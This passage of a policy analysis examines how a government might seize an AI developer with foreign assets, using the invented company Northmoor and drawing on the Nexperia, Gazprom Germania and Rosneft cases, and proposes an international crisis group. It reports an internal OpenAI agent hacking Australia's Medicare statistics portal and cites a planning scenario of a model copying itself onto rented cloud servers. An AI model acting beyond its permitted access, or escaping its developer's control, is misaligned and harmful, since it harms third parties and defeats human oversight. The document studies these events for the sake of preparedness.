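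Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, considers a government seizure of the two classes of shares that control Anthropic and warns that engineers could flee. If they did, the government would keep the code and the weights but lose people who know how to train the next model. Lehman's administrators in London had a similar worry about people and records, even though they only had to wind the company down.

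Visas make it harder for some staff to quit right away. A British Skilled Worker visa depends on the employer that sponsors it, and a researcher who leaves usually has about 60 days to find a new sponsor or other permission to stay. But Britain decides who gets these visas, so they give the US government no direct control over researchers in London. If Britain wanted researchers to leave an American-run company but stay in the country, it could give them Global Talent visas, which do not depend on any employer.

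The home state may lose more of the foreign staff's work to its own security rules than to resignations. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, called a *deemed export*, even inside the United States. In June, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two of the company's models this way. If the US government took over Northmoor because it considered a model dangerous, it would probably keep the English researchers away from that model too, leaving it with a laboratory that could not work on the company's most important product. Such a rule could do enormous damage at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

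### Customers of a foreign sales company

Anthropic and OpenAI both have Irish companies that contract with many of their European customers, and Northmoor's Irish subsidiary does the same. If the US government controlled the parent, it could choose the subsidiary's directors and receive its dividends. The subsidiary would still have to provide the service to its customers, pay Irish tax and follow EU data protection law, and it would still depend on the parent for the model.

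A foreign customer with a valid contract can therefore lose the service overnight. The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted up to 18 days. Whether customers can claim damages depends on the contract, and many contracts excuse a supplier that stops service to obey the law. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might send requests to the suspended models, including tools that switch automatically to a developer's latest model. It also told them to prepare for export controls on other frontier models. A customer that follows this advice will find it easier to leave an American developer after a takeover.

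A developer could lose a lot of foreign business after a state takeover. Anthropic reported in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, although the foreign share of revenue may be quite different. Some contracts also cover many countries. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, had agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. A government that took over a developer for its profits would have to keep customers like this, but one that wanted to contain a model might cut off their access itself.

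### What the US government would get from each asset

The table assumes that the US government takes control of Northmoor Inc. through its shares. The last column is inferred from the law and from the real developers' arrangements.

| Asset | Usual owner | Who can physically command it | Main law | What the US government obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the United States | Northmoor Inc. | Its administrators and the site operator | American | A working copy |
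| Weights in Norway or the UAE | Northmoor Inc. | Whoever has the keys; the site operator, if the model is running | Host state's law for the server; unclear for the trade secret | A chance to use or delete that copy |
| Keys and administrator accounts | Northmoor Inc., under contracts with cloud companies | A few employees and the cloud companies | The contract's governing law, often American | Control of the known copies, if these people cooperate |
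| Leased data center abroad | A landlord or joint venture | The operator, the power company and local police | Host state's | The lease and its bills |
| Partner's chips in the UAE | A company such as G42 | The partner and the UAE government | UAE law and American export rules | A contract for computing time, and leverage over future deliveries |
| Researchers in England | Nobody; the English subsidiary employs them | The researchers themselves | English employment law and British immigration law | Control of an employer they can leave |
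| European customers' contracts | The Irish subsidiary | Northmoor's engineers, who can cut off the service | The contract's governing law and EU data law | Income for as long as the customers stay |

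## The Nexperia takeover and foreign resistance

In the fall of 2025, the Dutch government and a Dutch court took much of the control over Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner and large factories in China. The Chinese government restricted exports from those factories, and their managers stopped following orders from the Dutch head office. A year later Nexperia was operating as two rival businesses. Nexperia is a closer comparison for an AI developer than a failing bank is, because it was not bankrupt when the Dutch intervened and they wanted to keep its factories and know-how in Europe.

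Nexperia, once part of the Dutch company Philips, makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies need in huge numbers. Wingtech, an electronics company based in Shenzhen, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The group's top company, Nexperia Holding B.V., is in Nijmegen, so the Netherlands is the group's home state, while China is both a host state and the home of the owner.

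### Two Dutch interventions

On September 18, 2025, the Dutch economics ministry began to receive reports alleging that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's founder, was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, a timeline for parliament by the economics minister, Vincent Karremans (2025), adds that there were advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved.

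On September 30 Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law for keeping essential goods available, which the government had last used in 1952. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European company or the supply of chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2025). Normal production could continue. The order covered 30 Nexperia subsidiaries, branches and offices around the world, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*.

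Karremans objected to calling this a takeover. In a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025), he wrote that the state had only become a supervisor that could stop decisions against the public interest. This veto gave the state partial control of the company, but it did not let him run the factories or choose the directors.

The court's measures went further. On October 1 several of Nexperia's own directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run, to investigate Nexperia. The judges suspended Zhang that day or the next (accounts differ). After a hearing on October 6 and 7, they extended his suspension, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a trustee. Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary, still owns the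 shares but no longer has a majority of the votes, according to Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The judges left Yuching one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 30, 2025 | October 1 or 2 and October 7, 2025 |
| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act | Ordinary company law |
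| Who asked for it | Nobody; the minister acted on his own authority | Several Nexperia directors |
| Purpose | To keep production and know-how in Europe | To protect the company itself |
| Main effect | A veto over major decisions | A suspended chief executive and a trustee who votes the shares |
| Later history | Suspended on November 19, 2025 | Still in force in November 2026 |

The government called the court case completely separate from its order. In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It said the government's order had played no role in its decision. The chamber had its own reasons to doubt Nexperia's management, including a badly handled conflict of interest and a change of strategy without internal consultation.

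But the state joined the court case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests, as a letter of December 3 in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025) also confirms. Karremans (2025) explained in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* that the state did this because the order reached foreign factories only through the head office's control over its subsidiaries. The order therefore depended on the board's cooperation, and suspending Zhang made that cooperation more likely. Wingtech appealed in November 2025, arguing among other things that the state's role had made the October rulings unfair (Just Auto).

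The minister and the court acted on separate legal grounds, and the court could have acted without the minister. But the minister needed someone at the top of the company who would obey him, and the court's measures gave him that.

American export rules were part of the background. In December 2024 the United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies named on it. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that on the day of the Dutch order, the US government published a rule extending these restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. In his first letter to parliament on the case, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), Karremans said he had acted without instructions from any other country.

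He informed Britain and Germany on the day of the order, because Nexperia has important factories there and he wanted adequate supervision of compliance. He informed the United States and China almost immediately afterward, and the European Commission soon after. He had told none of them in advance, because a leak might have hastened the transfers he was trying to stop.

### China's export controls

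Nexperia makes its chips in two stages. Factories mainly in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, each holding many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. The Asian plants need wafers to operate, and without those plants the European factories have nothing to sell to most customers.

On October 4, four days after the Dutch order, the Chinese government introduced export controls aimed specifically at Nexperia. The company's Chinese sites needed a license to deliver chips to customers, and long delays left some customers without enough chips to keep their production lines running. The controls hurt companies far beyond the Netherlands, which gave other governments a reason to want a quick settlement.

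On November 1 the White House announced that a wider trade deal with China included restoring Nexperia's chip supplies. Chinese officials began granting exceptions, and on November 19 Karremans suspended his order, 50 days after issuing it. He told parliament that the suspension would help the talks with China and that he expected China to keep granting licenses. Nexperia still had to inform him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

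Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* had one of that day's overstated headlines, though its text noted that the court's measures were unaffected. Zhang remained suspended and the trustee still had the votes. In December Karremans said the government was keeping the order in reserve. The order could last at most a year, so it should have expired by October 2026 unless suspending the order paused the time limit.

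China used export controls to win the suspension of the minister's order, but they did not return Nexperia to Wingtech. The reason was partly constitutional, since Karremans could suspend his own order in exchange for chips but could not offer China a court ruling. He stressed the judges' independence in the talks. A government that takes control through an independent court has less to bargain with, and a foreign state gains less by pressuring it.

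### The Chinese factories break away

The company was already splitting in October 2025, when Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from head office in Nijmegen. Head office accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorized bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Nexperia (2026) later also accused them of misappropriating company seals. In China, a contract stamped with a company's official seal is usually binding on the company.

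Nexperia B.V., the head office, had a strong legal position in this dispute because it owned all or nearly all of the shares in its main Chinese companies and, unlike the Turkish owner of Koza Ltd in England, did not face a founder with a blocking share. But to replace the managers, it would have had to register the changes with Chinese officials and probably ask Chinese courts or police to help it recover the seals and enter the buildings. It had little chance of getting this help while the Chinese government opposed the Dutch intervention. Nexperia now says it has no control over these businesses.

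Head office could apply pressure of its own, and on October 26 it stopped supplying wafers to the plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Nexperia denies that it halted shipments altogether and says it sold wafers directly to customers. *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes Wingtech's loss of 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026 to the halt. Wingtech had made a profit of 474 million yuan a year earlier. Its revenue fell 94 percent, though presumably much of this was because it could no longer count the sales of companies it did not control.

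The Chinese unit then set out to do without Dutch wafers. Its chief executive, Zhang Qiuming, said at a product launch in Shanghai in August 2026 that it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff. Zhang also said that it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in that time and was approaching fully local production, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* in the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, 2026). These are the company's own claims, made at a marketing event. The whole group shipped more than 100 billion chips a year before the split, so 40 billion would be a considerable business but would fall well short of replacing that output, and some of those chips probably came from wafers already in stock. There is less reason to doubt that the unit is moving toward independence, because head office is also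 preparing for a permanent split by adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers.

The unit also lost access to the group's computer systems. According to Wingtech, employees' accounts stopped working in March 2026, and by the end of August the unit had new business software whose data it controlled.

Cutting off the wafers therefore worked best at the beginning. Over time the Chinese unit could find other sources, and each one reduced what head office could offer in a settlement. Karremans had defended his order by arguing that supplies were safest when Europe and Asia depended on each other. A year later the two regions depended on each other less, although the European factories he had feared losing were still in Europe.

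### Orders from Dongguan and Amsterdam

In May 2026 Wingtech and Yuching sued Nexperia Holding, Nexperia B.V., the group's equipment maker ITEC and three executives in the Intermediate People's Court in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. According to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), Wingtech argued that the defendants had unlawfully carried out or assisted discriminatory Dutch measures. Wingtech also asked the court to restore its control.

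In August, before the case had gone to trial, the court froze about 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia B.V. and ITEC, along with Nexperia B.V.'s stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries and ITEC's stake in a fifth. Nexperia said the freeze did not affect its daily operations, Euronext reported. That is plausible, because Nexperia had already lost control of the five subsidiaries. But it cannot sell or restructure them until August 2029 unless the court agrees. Since Wingtech asked for the freeze, it could presumably ask the court to lift it, so in practice the ruling gives Wingtech a veto over any deal to divide the group.

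Such a deal was under discussion by the fall. Wingtech disclosed on November 4 that the court-appointed officials running Nexperia had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials replied that Wingtech had misrepresented confidential talks, and denied seeking to divide the company or preparing to sell a majority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) compares the two accounts, using Wingtech's stock exchange filings and Nexperia's statements.

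By then Nexperia had filed its own lawsuit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and the Chinese unit, estimating its damages at $2 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court had granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU. In China, the Dongguan court had issued another ruling on November 2, which Wingtech could use to try to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property and other assets.

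The Enterprise Chamber responded on November 11 by ordering Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. Wingtech had asked for the Amsterdam investigation to be called off and, if it continued, for all of Nexperia B.V.'s shares for free. The judges also barred Wingtech from using the November 2 ruling to block asset sales or the search for investors, and described its conduct as an "abuse of law". Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) presents the measures as protection against interference by the owner.

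Most of these obligations carry a penalty of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total. Penalties for violating one obligation every day would reach its cap in 20 days.

Wingtech rejected the ruling and said it would appeal. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports Wingtech's view that the ruling was an *anti-suit injunction*, an order from one country's court that bars a party from suing in another. Such an order does not bind the foreign court, but the party faces punishment if it continues. Wingtech said that the Dutch ruling had no legal effect in China and warned that anyone who helped violate the Dongguan rulings could face liability there. As of November 16, Wingtech had not announced that it was withdrawing the claims.

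Wingtech is probably right that Chinese courts would not enforce the Amsterdam ruling. They generally recognize final foreign judgments under a treaty or reciprocity, and this was an interim order aimed at a case already before a Chinese court. But the Dutch court can collect a penalty without China's help, because Wingtech's largest foreign asset, its stake in Nexperia, is in the Netherlands. Similarly, the Dongguan court does not need Dutch help to hold Nexperia's Chinese stakes.

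Neither court can give its own side the whole company. Outsiders may be most at risk, such as Tata Electronics and Polar Semiconductor, which Wingtech says the Amsterdam court named among Nexperia's partners. An investor with factories or customers in China would have to consider Wingtech's warning before buying a stake, even if the purchase were legal in the Netherlands.

### Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland

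Germany met a different kind of resistance in 2022, when it put the German subsidiaries of two Russian state energy companies under trusteeship. One of them, Gazprom Germania, owned gas traders, pipelines and storage sites in Germany and a trading business in London. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, its Russian parent tried to transfer the company to a little-known new owner, which ordered it to be liquidated. On April 4 the German government gave the shareholders' voting rights to its network regulator, which could use them to replace the managers.

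The London business kept trading under German control, and Britain did not try to take it over. Russia had no factory to hold on to, but it controlled gas supplies. In May 2022 it imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, which then had to buy replacement gas at very high prices. Germany lent the company about €10 billion to keep it going, renamed it Securing Energy for Europe, and took full ownership in November. The group's Singapore company also stopped delivering liquefied gas to GAIL, an Indian state company, which went to arbitration and settled in 2025 for $285 million.

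Germany placed Rosneft Deutschland under trusteeship in September 2022. The company had stakes in three refineries, including a majority of the one at Schwedt, which supplies much of Berlin's fuel. Rosneft sued, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in March 2023. The judges accepted that suppliers and banks might have stopped doing business with the company without the trusteeship. Germany was already planning to stop buying Russian oil, so Russia had less leverage over it.

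Transferring an owner's votes to a trustee, however, may not remove the legal risks of that owner's stake. Rosneft still owned the shares, so when the United States imposed sanctions on it in October 2025, the German companies needed an American license so that banks and suppliers could keep dealing with them. Nexperia has a similar problem because Wingtech is on the Entity List. Nexperia's court-appointed officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would put the business at serious risk under various countries' export controls.

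Russia also retaliated against other companies. In April 2023 President Putin put a state agency in temporary charge of the Russian power plants owned by Uniper, which the German government had nationalized, and by the Finnish company Fortum. A government planning a takeover therefore has to consider all the assets its companies hold in the other country, not only the company it is taking over.

Germany had an easier time than the Netherlands mainly because most of what it wanted was in Germany or a friendly country. It could also buy gas elsewhere, though at a very high price. The Netherlands could not order Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, China, to package the company's wafers.

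### Claims under investment treaties

A foreign owner that loses control of a company can also bring a claim under an investment treaty. In these treaties, governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to take their property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation. Most let the investor take its claim directly to independent arbitrators, so it does not have to rely on its own government or the other country's courts. Wingtech said in August 2026 that it might bring a claim under the treaty between China and the Netherlands.

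The Dutch government could reply that nobody has taken Wingtech's shares. But arbitrators can find an *indirect expropriation* if a state deprives an owner of most of the value or control of its property for long enough, even if the owner keeps the title. The 50-day veto would be a weak basis for such a claim. The court's measures, which have lasted more than a year, would be a stronger one, and a forced sale would be stronger still.

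Karremans's distinction between his order and the court's measures would help the Netherlands less here than it might expect, because in international law a state is responsible for the acts of its courts as well as its ministers. But arbitrators are usually reluctant to second-guess a court that applied ordinary company law in good faith, so Wingtech would need good evidence of discrimination or serious unfairness.

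Winning would not give Wingtech back its company, because arbitrators usually award money. Arbitration can also take years, and a case can fail before anyone considers its merits. Ping An, a Chinese insurer that had been the largest shareholder in Fortis, brought a claim against Belgium over the bank's breakup. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 because the treaty Ping An relied on did not cover a dispute that had begun under an older treaty. Even an investor that wins may not collect. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority owners of the oil company Yukos, who were still searching for Russian assets more than a decade later.

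How much these treaties would matter in a takeover of an AI developer depends on where its shareholders are. If the US government seized Northmoor Inc., the invented developer, and paid too little, American shareholders could sue only in American courts. British, Norwegian, Japanese and Emirati shareholders would mostly be in the same position, because their countries have no treaty with the United States that lets investors bring claims. A Singaporean fund could use the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States, but that agreement also lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Treaty claims would probably cost the US government little.

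Investment treaties might be more useful against a host state. If the UAE kept Northmoor's computers and weights, the American parent would have no treaty to rely on. Britain has one with the UAE, so the English subsidiary might have a claim if it had signed the data center contract and owned the equipment. Arbitrators might ask whether a company that a foreign government controls for security reasons still counts as an ordinary investor.

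### Wafers and weights

An AI developer's foreign subsidiaries could break away as Nexperia's did. English courts would probably support Northmoor's new American board against a manager who refused to leave, but in a country whose government opposed the takeover, a manager could stay, hire guards and keep running the subsidiary. The most important question in advance is therefore whether the police and courts in each host state would help the parent, which can't be determined from a list of shareholdings.

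The two halves of Nexperia needed each other far more than the two halves of Northmoor would. The Dongguan plant had skilled workers and machines, but it ran short of wafers when head office stopped sending them, and it took most of a year to arrange its own supply. A data center in the UAE with a usable copy of Northmoor's weights and enough chips could keep serving the model from the first day. The Dutch head office stopped the wafers 26 days after the minister's order. If Northmoor's new board waited that long to withdraw the encryption keys, it might be too late to protect the weights.

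A working copy of the model would also change the bargaining. China and the Netherlands both had reasons to settle in November 2025, because chips were piling up on one side and car factories were stopping on the other. In the game between home and host, this split was hurting both players badly. A UAE company with its own copy would lose little from a split at first and more as the model aged, whereas the cutoff in Dongguan hurt most at the start.

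Retaliation could also come from countries that host none of Northmoor's offices. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines and Korean memory. A government that controlled one of these supplies could restrict it for a single customer, as China did with Nexperia. The restriction would take effect slowly, because existing data centers would keep running, and it would be very risky for a country that depends on the United States for its defense.

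Whether a takeover succeeds depends on why the government did it. The Netherlands wanted to keep production and know-how in Europe. It has done so thus far, but the takeover led to a long dispute and the loss of the Chinese plants. A government that took over an AI developer for its technology might accept a similar result, but a government that wanted to contain a dangerous model could not.

The closest AI equivalent to Nexperia may be Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent. If the British government put DeepMind's British companies under a trustee, the United States would be in China's position, because the owner and much of the essential equipment are there. Google could cut DeepMind's researchers off from its servers within minutes. The researchers would keep their knowledge, but they would need chips to train a new model, and the US government could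 restrict chip exports to Britain.

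## A crisis management group for an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a plan to give an AI developer a crisis management group (CMG) like those for global banks. Some proposals come close. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments draft agreements now for use in an AI crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where governments, AI developers and cloud companies would file their plans for particular emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a developer's activities as a whole instead of only its models, which is closest to bank practice because each CMG deals with one named bank.

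None of these proposals is about a state takeover, so the group described here for Northmoor, the invented developer, is an inference from them and from bank practice.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline, with dates taken from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

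OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on September 10 by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

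Word of the breach therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. A crisis management group could have done little about the first 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. A duty to notify and the phone number of an official on call could easily have shortened the other 38.

Existing reporting rules might not have helped. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines of two days for some incidents and five for others. But those reports go to European authorities, who have no general duty to notify the Australian government.

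### What existing international bodies do

A Just Security article on sexualized deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok concluded that diplomatic channels for a rapid joint response to AI harms "simply do not exist". It made an exception for police forces' 24-hour contact points under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. These can help preserve evidence, but they have no role in deciding who runs a company.

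The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The institutes compare methods and test models together, so their staff know one another and understand the technology. But most of them cannot give a company orders, and neither Norway nor the UAE was a founding member. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria (*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*), which would help governments compare incidents afterward.

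Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models, and the FSB was considering what it could do within its mandate (FSB (2026)). That mandate, financial stability, might cover an AI failure that stopped payments, but probably not the seizure of a solvent developer.

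Britain has the most ambitious plan. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
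- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which will publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The compact could create the duty to notify that was missing in the Medicare case, but in the announcement Burnham did not cover takeovers or say which government would act in an emergency. Norway and the UAE are not members of the G20, so two of Northmoor's three most important hosts might have no vote on the text. Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Parliament passes that law, a promise in the compact would give British officials no new powers.

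### Members and chair

A country should belong to Northmoor's group if something or someone on its territory could defeat a takeover, such as a copy of the weights, chips that can run the model, the people who control the encryption keys, or researchers who could rebuild the model. Britain, Norway and the UAE would qualify. Northmoor has only a sales company in Ireland, so the group could keep Ireland informed without giving it a seat.

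Each government should send an agency that can issue orders at any hour. For the United States, that might be the Commerce Department, which used export law against two Anthropic models in June. Britain could send the officials who administer its investment screening law, with the AI Security Institute as technical adviser. Northmoor and its cloud companies could attend part of each meeting, as banks do in their own crisis management groups. They should not see the takeover plan, because founders who knew the details could give themselves a blocking share in the English subsidiary.

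In banking, the home authority chairs the group, and host authorities mostly accept this because they are all worried about the same failing bank. Northmoor's hosts may worry more about the US government than about the company. It would help to have a deputy chair from a host country who can call meetings and keeps a separate copy of the group's records. The deputy could not stop an American takeover, but could still convene the group if the United States tried to avoid awkward questions by cancelling meetings. Google DeepMind would need something closer to joint chairs, because its parent is American and its headquarters are in London.

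### The cooperation agreement

Chatham House recommends that draft agreements fix their scope and main duties in advance and leave the other parts as modules, so governments can choose the ones that suit the crisis. For Northmoor, the fixed part might bar anyone from copying or moving the weights for the first 72 hours and require any member planning to act alone to tell the others first.

The modules could each cover one reason for a takeover. Norway might readily promise to help contain a dangerous model or keep the service running if Northmoor went bankrupt, but it might refuse to help the United States take over the company for military use or for its profits. A single agreement covering all four reasons would probably fail because of the last two.

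Hosts would also want a credible promise of something in return. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to carry out their filed plans. Governments could similarly set aside computing capacity for a host and release it monthly.

### Sharing plans without leaking them

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from the formal notice a developer sends to an authority after an incident. A crisis management group would need both, and a file on the company. Northmoor's file would list every known copy of the weights, who operates each site, who can issue keys, how fast data can leave the building, and which subsidiaries have unusual shares. It would not include the weights, keys or passwords themselves.

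Such a file could leak. If 50 officials could read it and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39 percent. With ten readers, it would be about 10 percent. Mengesha would share the list of emergency scenarios widely but restrict the filed responses to those who need them. Northmoor's group could go further and show Norway only the pages about Norway, under the bank rule that nobody passes on information without the supplier's consent.

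These precautions have limits, because a list of where the weights are would help a thief even without the keys, and government computers are not especially secure. Burnham said in November that AI tools appeared to have enabled a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Restricting access to the file also means fewer officials know what to do when the usual person can't be reached.

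The decision to carry out a takeover needs more secrecy than the standing plan does. In the Nexperia case, the Dutch government warned no other government in advance because it feared a leak. Members of Northmoor's group could know for years how a takeover would work without knowing that one was about to happen.

### Triggers for notice

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) has the most developed set of triggers. It assesses an incident against eight criteria, including whether AI helped to cause it, how severe the harm is, and whether containing it requires several countries. The outcome is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" if neither is needed. Three events lead straight to escalation, even before anyone has proved harm: theft of a model's weights, loss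 of control by the developer, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report every case of smallpox.

Current laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier AI counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury, death or property damage. But a developer can see the weights leave its servers without ever learning what the thief does with them.

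The Medicare breach would probably have qualified as an escalation, because an agent hacked a foreign government while doing research. Even if OpenAI had argued that it never lost control of the agent, the near-miss criterion might have triggered an alert.

A takeover needs some triggers of its own. Northmoor's group should hear when the home state cuts off foreign users, when a host orders a data center to keep its servers running, and when control of the keys changes. Officials can observe all of these events, whereas a trigger such as "unacceptable risk" would invite argument during a crisis. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pay together to avoid a disaster, and cooperation collapsed when nobody knew the exact threshold for disaster.

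The agreement would also have to cover military takeovers explicitly. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents and excluded the one about military targeting at an early step, because their framework follows existing legal exclusions. If Northmoor's agreement followed those exclusions too, the Pentagon could take over the company without having to notify anyone.

### Exercises

The Future Society (2026), reporting on a meeting of experts in Athens, found that the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether they have signed agreements on sharing AI risk information and joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. A country could do well on both measures without ever having practiced shutting down a model in a foreign data center.

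Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest a better test. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would need. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the widest range of scenarios. When they counted only actions that would decide the outcome, containing a deployed model ranked first. They treat these results as tentative because no more than two people rated each capability.

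Northmoor's group could practice both. It could put a dummy file the size of the real weights on the UAE servers, call the duty officer there at night, withdraw the keys, and time how long the servers take to stop. This exercise would show whether the operator's staff know whose instructions to follow, which a tabletop discussion might not.

Even a rehearsed plan may go unused in a crisis. Zhang (2026) notes in a law review article that American banks and regulators spent a great deal of time on the "living wills" and takeover powers created after 2008, but hardly anyone used either in the panic of March 2023.

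### States outside the group

Australia might not have qualified for a seat in a crisis management group for OpenAI, but an OpenAI agent hacked its health insurance portal. Countries without a seat therefore need at least a named contact who receives alerts. This would cost very little, and the network of AI safety institutes could keep the list of contacts.

Rival states would be harder to include. China would be unlikely to join a group that an American agency chairs, and the United States would not want to show China where Northmoor's weights are. But China does have an interest in preparing for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems in April 2025. Chatham House recommends emergency back-channels like the hotline between Washington and Moscow. An American official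 could use one to explain that the government had taken over Northmoor to contain a model and was not preparing an attack.

China would have no way to check this, and even with a hotline it could still restrict supplies to the company, as it did with Nexperia. Chatham House's own study of past crises found that they tend to produce cooperation when they harm all the major powers about equally. Cooperation seems less likely after a takeover by one of those powers, because the takeover helps that power and worries the others.

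The UAE is a more urgent case because it is the host most able to keep a working model, and a group of only close allies would leave it out. The United States could make membership a condition of the chip export license, and Northmoor could keep its newest weights out of any country that refused to join.

### Four ways to give a takeover effect in advance

Members can promise to cooperate, but a data center operator or a judge in a host country needs a legal reason to follow the new board's instructions. Governments could provide one in advance in four main ways.

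| Method | Time to prepare | Speed in a crisis | Legal force | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition statute | A year or more | Hours to weeks, depending on its deadline | Binds everyone in the host state | The host can refuse, or may feel bound to help an abusive takeover |
| Treaty | Months to years | Immediate for events it covers | Binds the states; some need a local law as well | A state can withdraw, and disputes are slow |
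| Conditions in site and chip contracts | Weeks, or at the next renewal | Minutes | Binds only the parties | The host government can override them |
| Parallel host orders | Months of drafting | Hours | Full force of each host's law | Each host decides on the day |

A recognition statute would extend Britain's approach to foreign bank resolutions to AI developers. It would need a trigger other than failure. It would also need a deadline for the recognition decision, since British law sets no deadline for banks. The host country would also have to judge whose interests the takeover served, and courts disagreed on that question over Agrokor.

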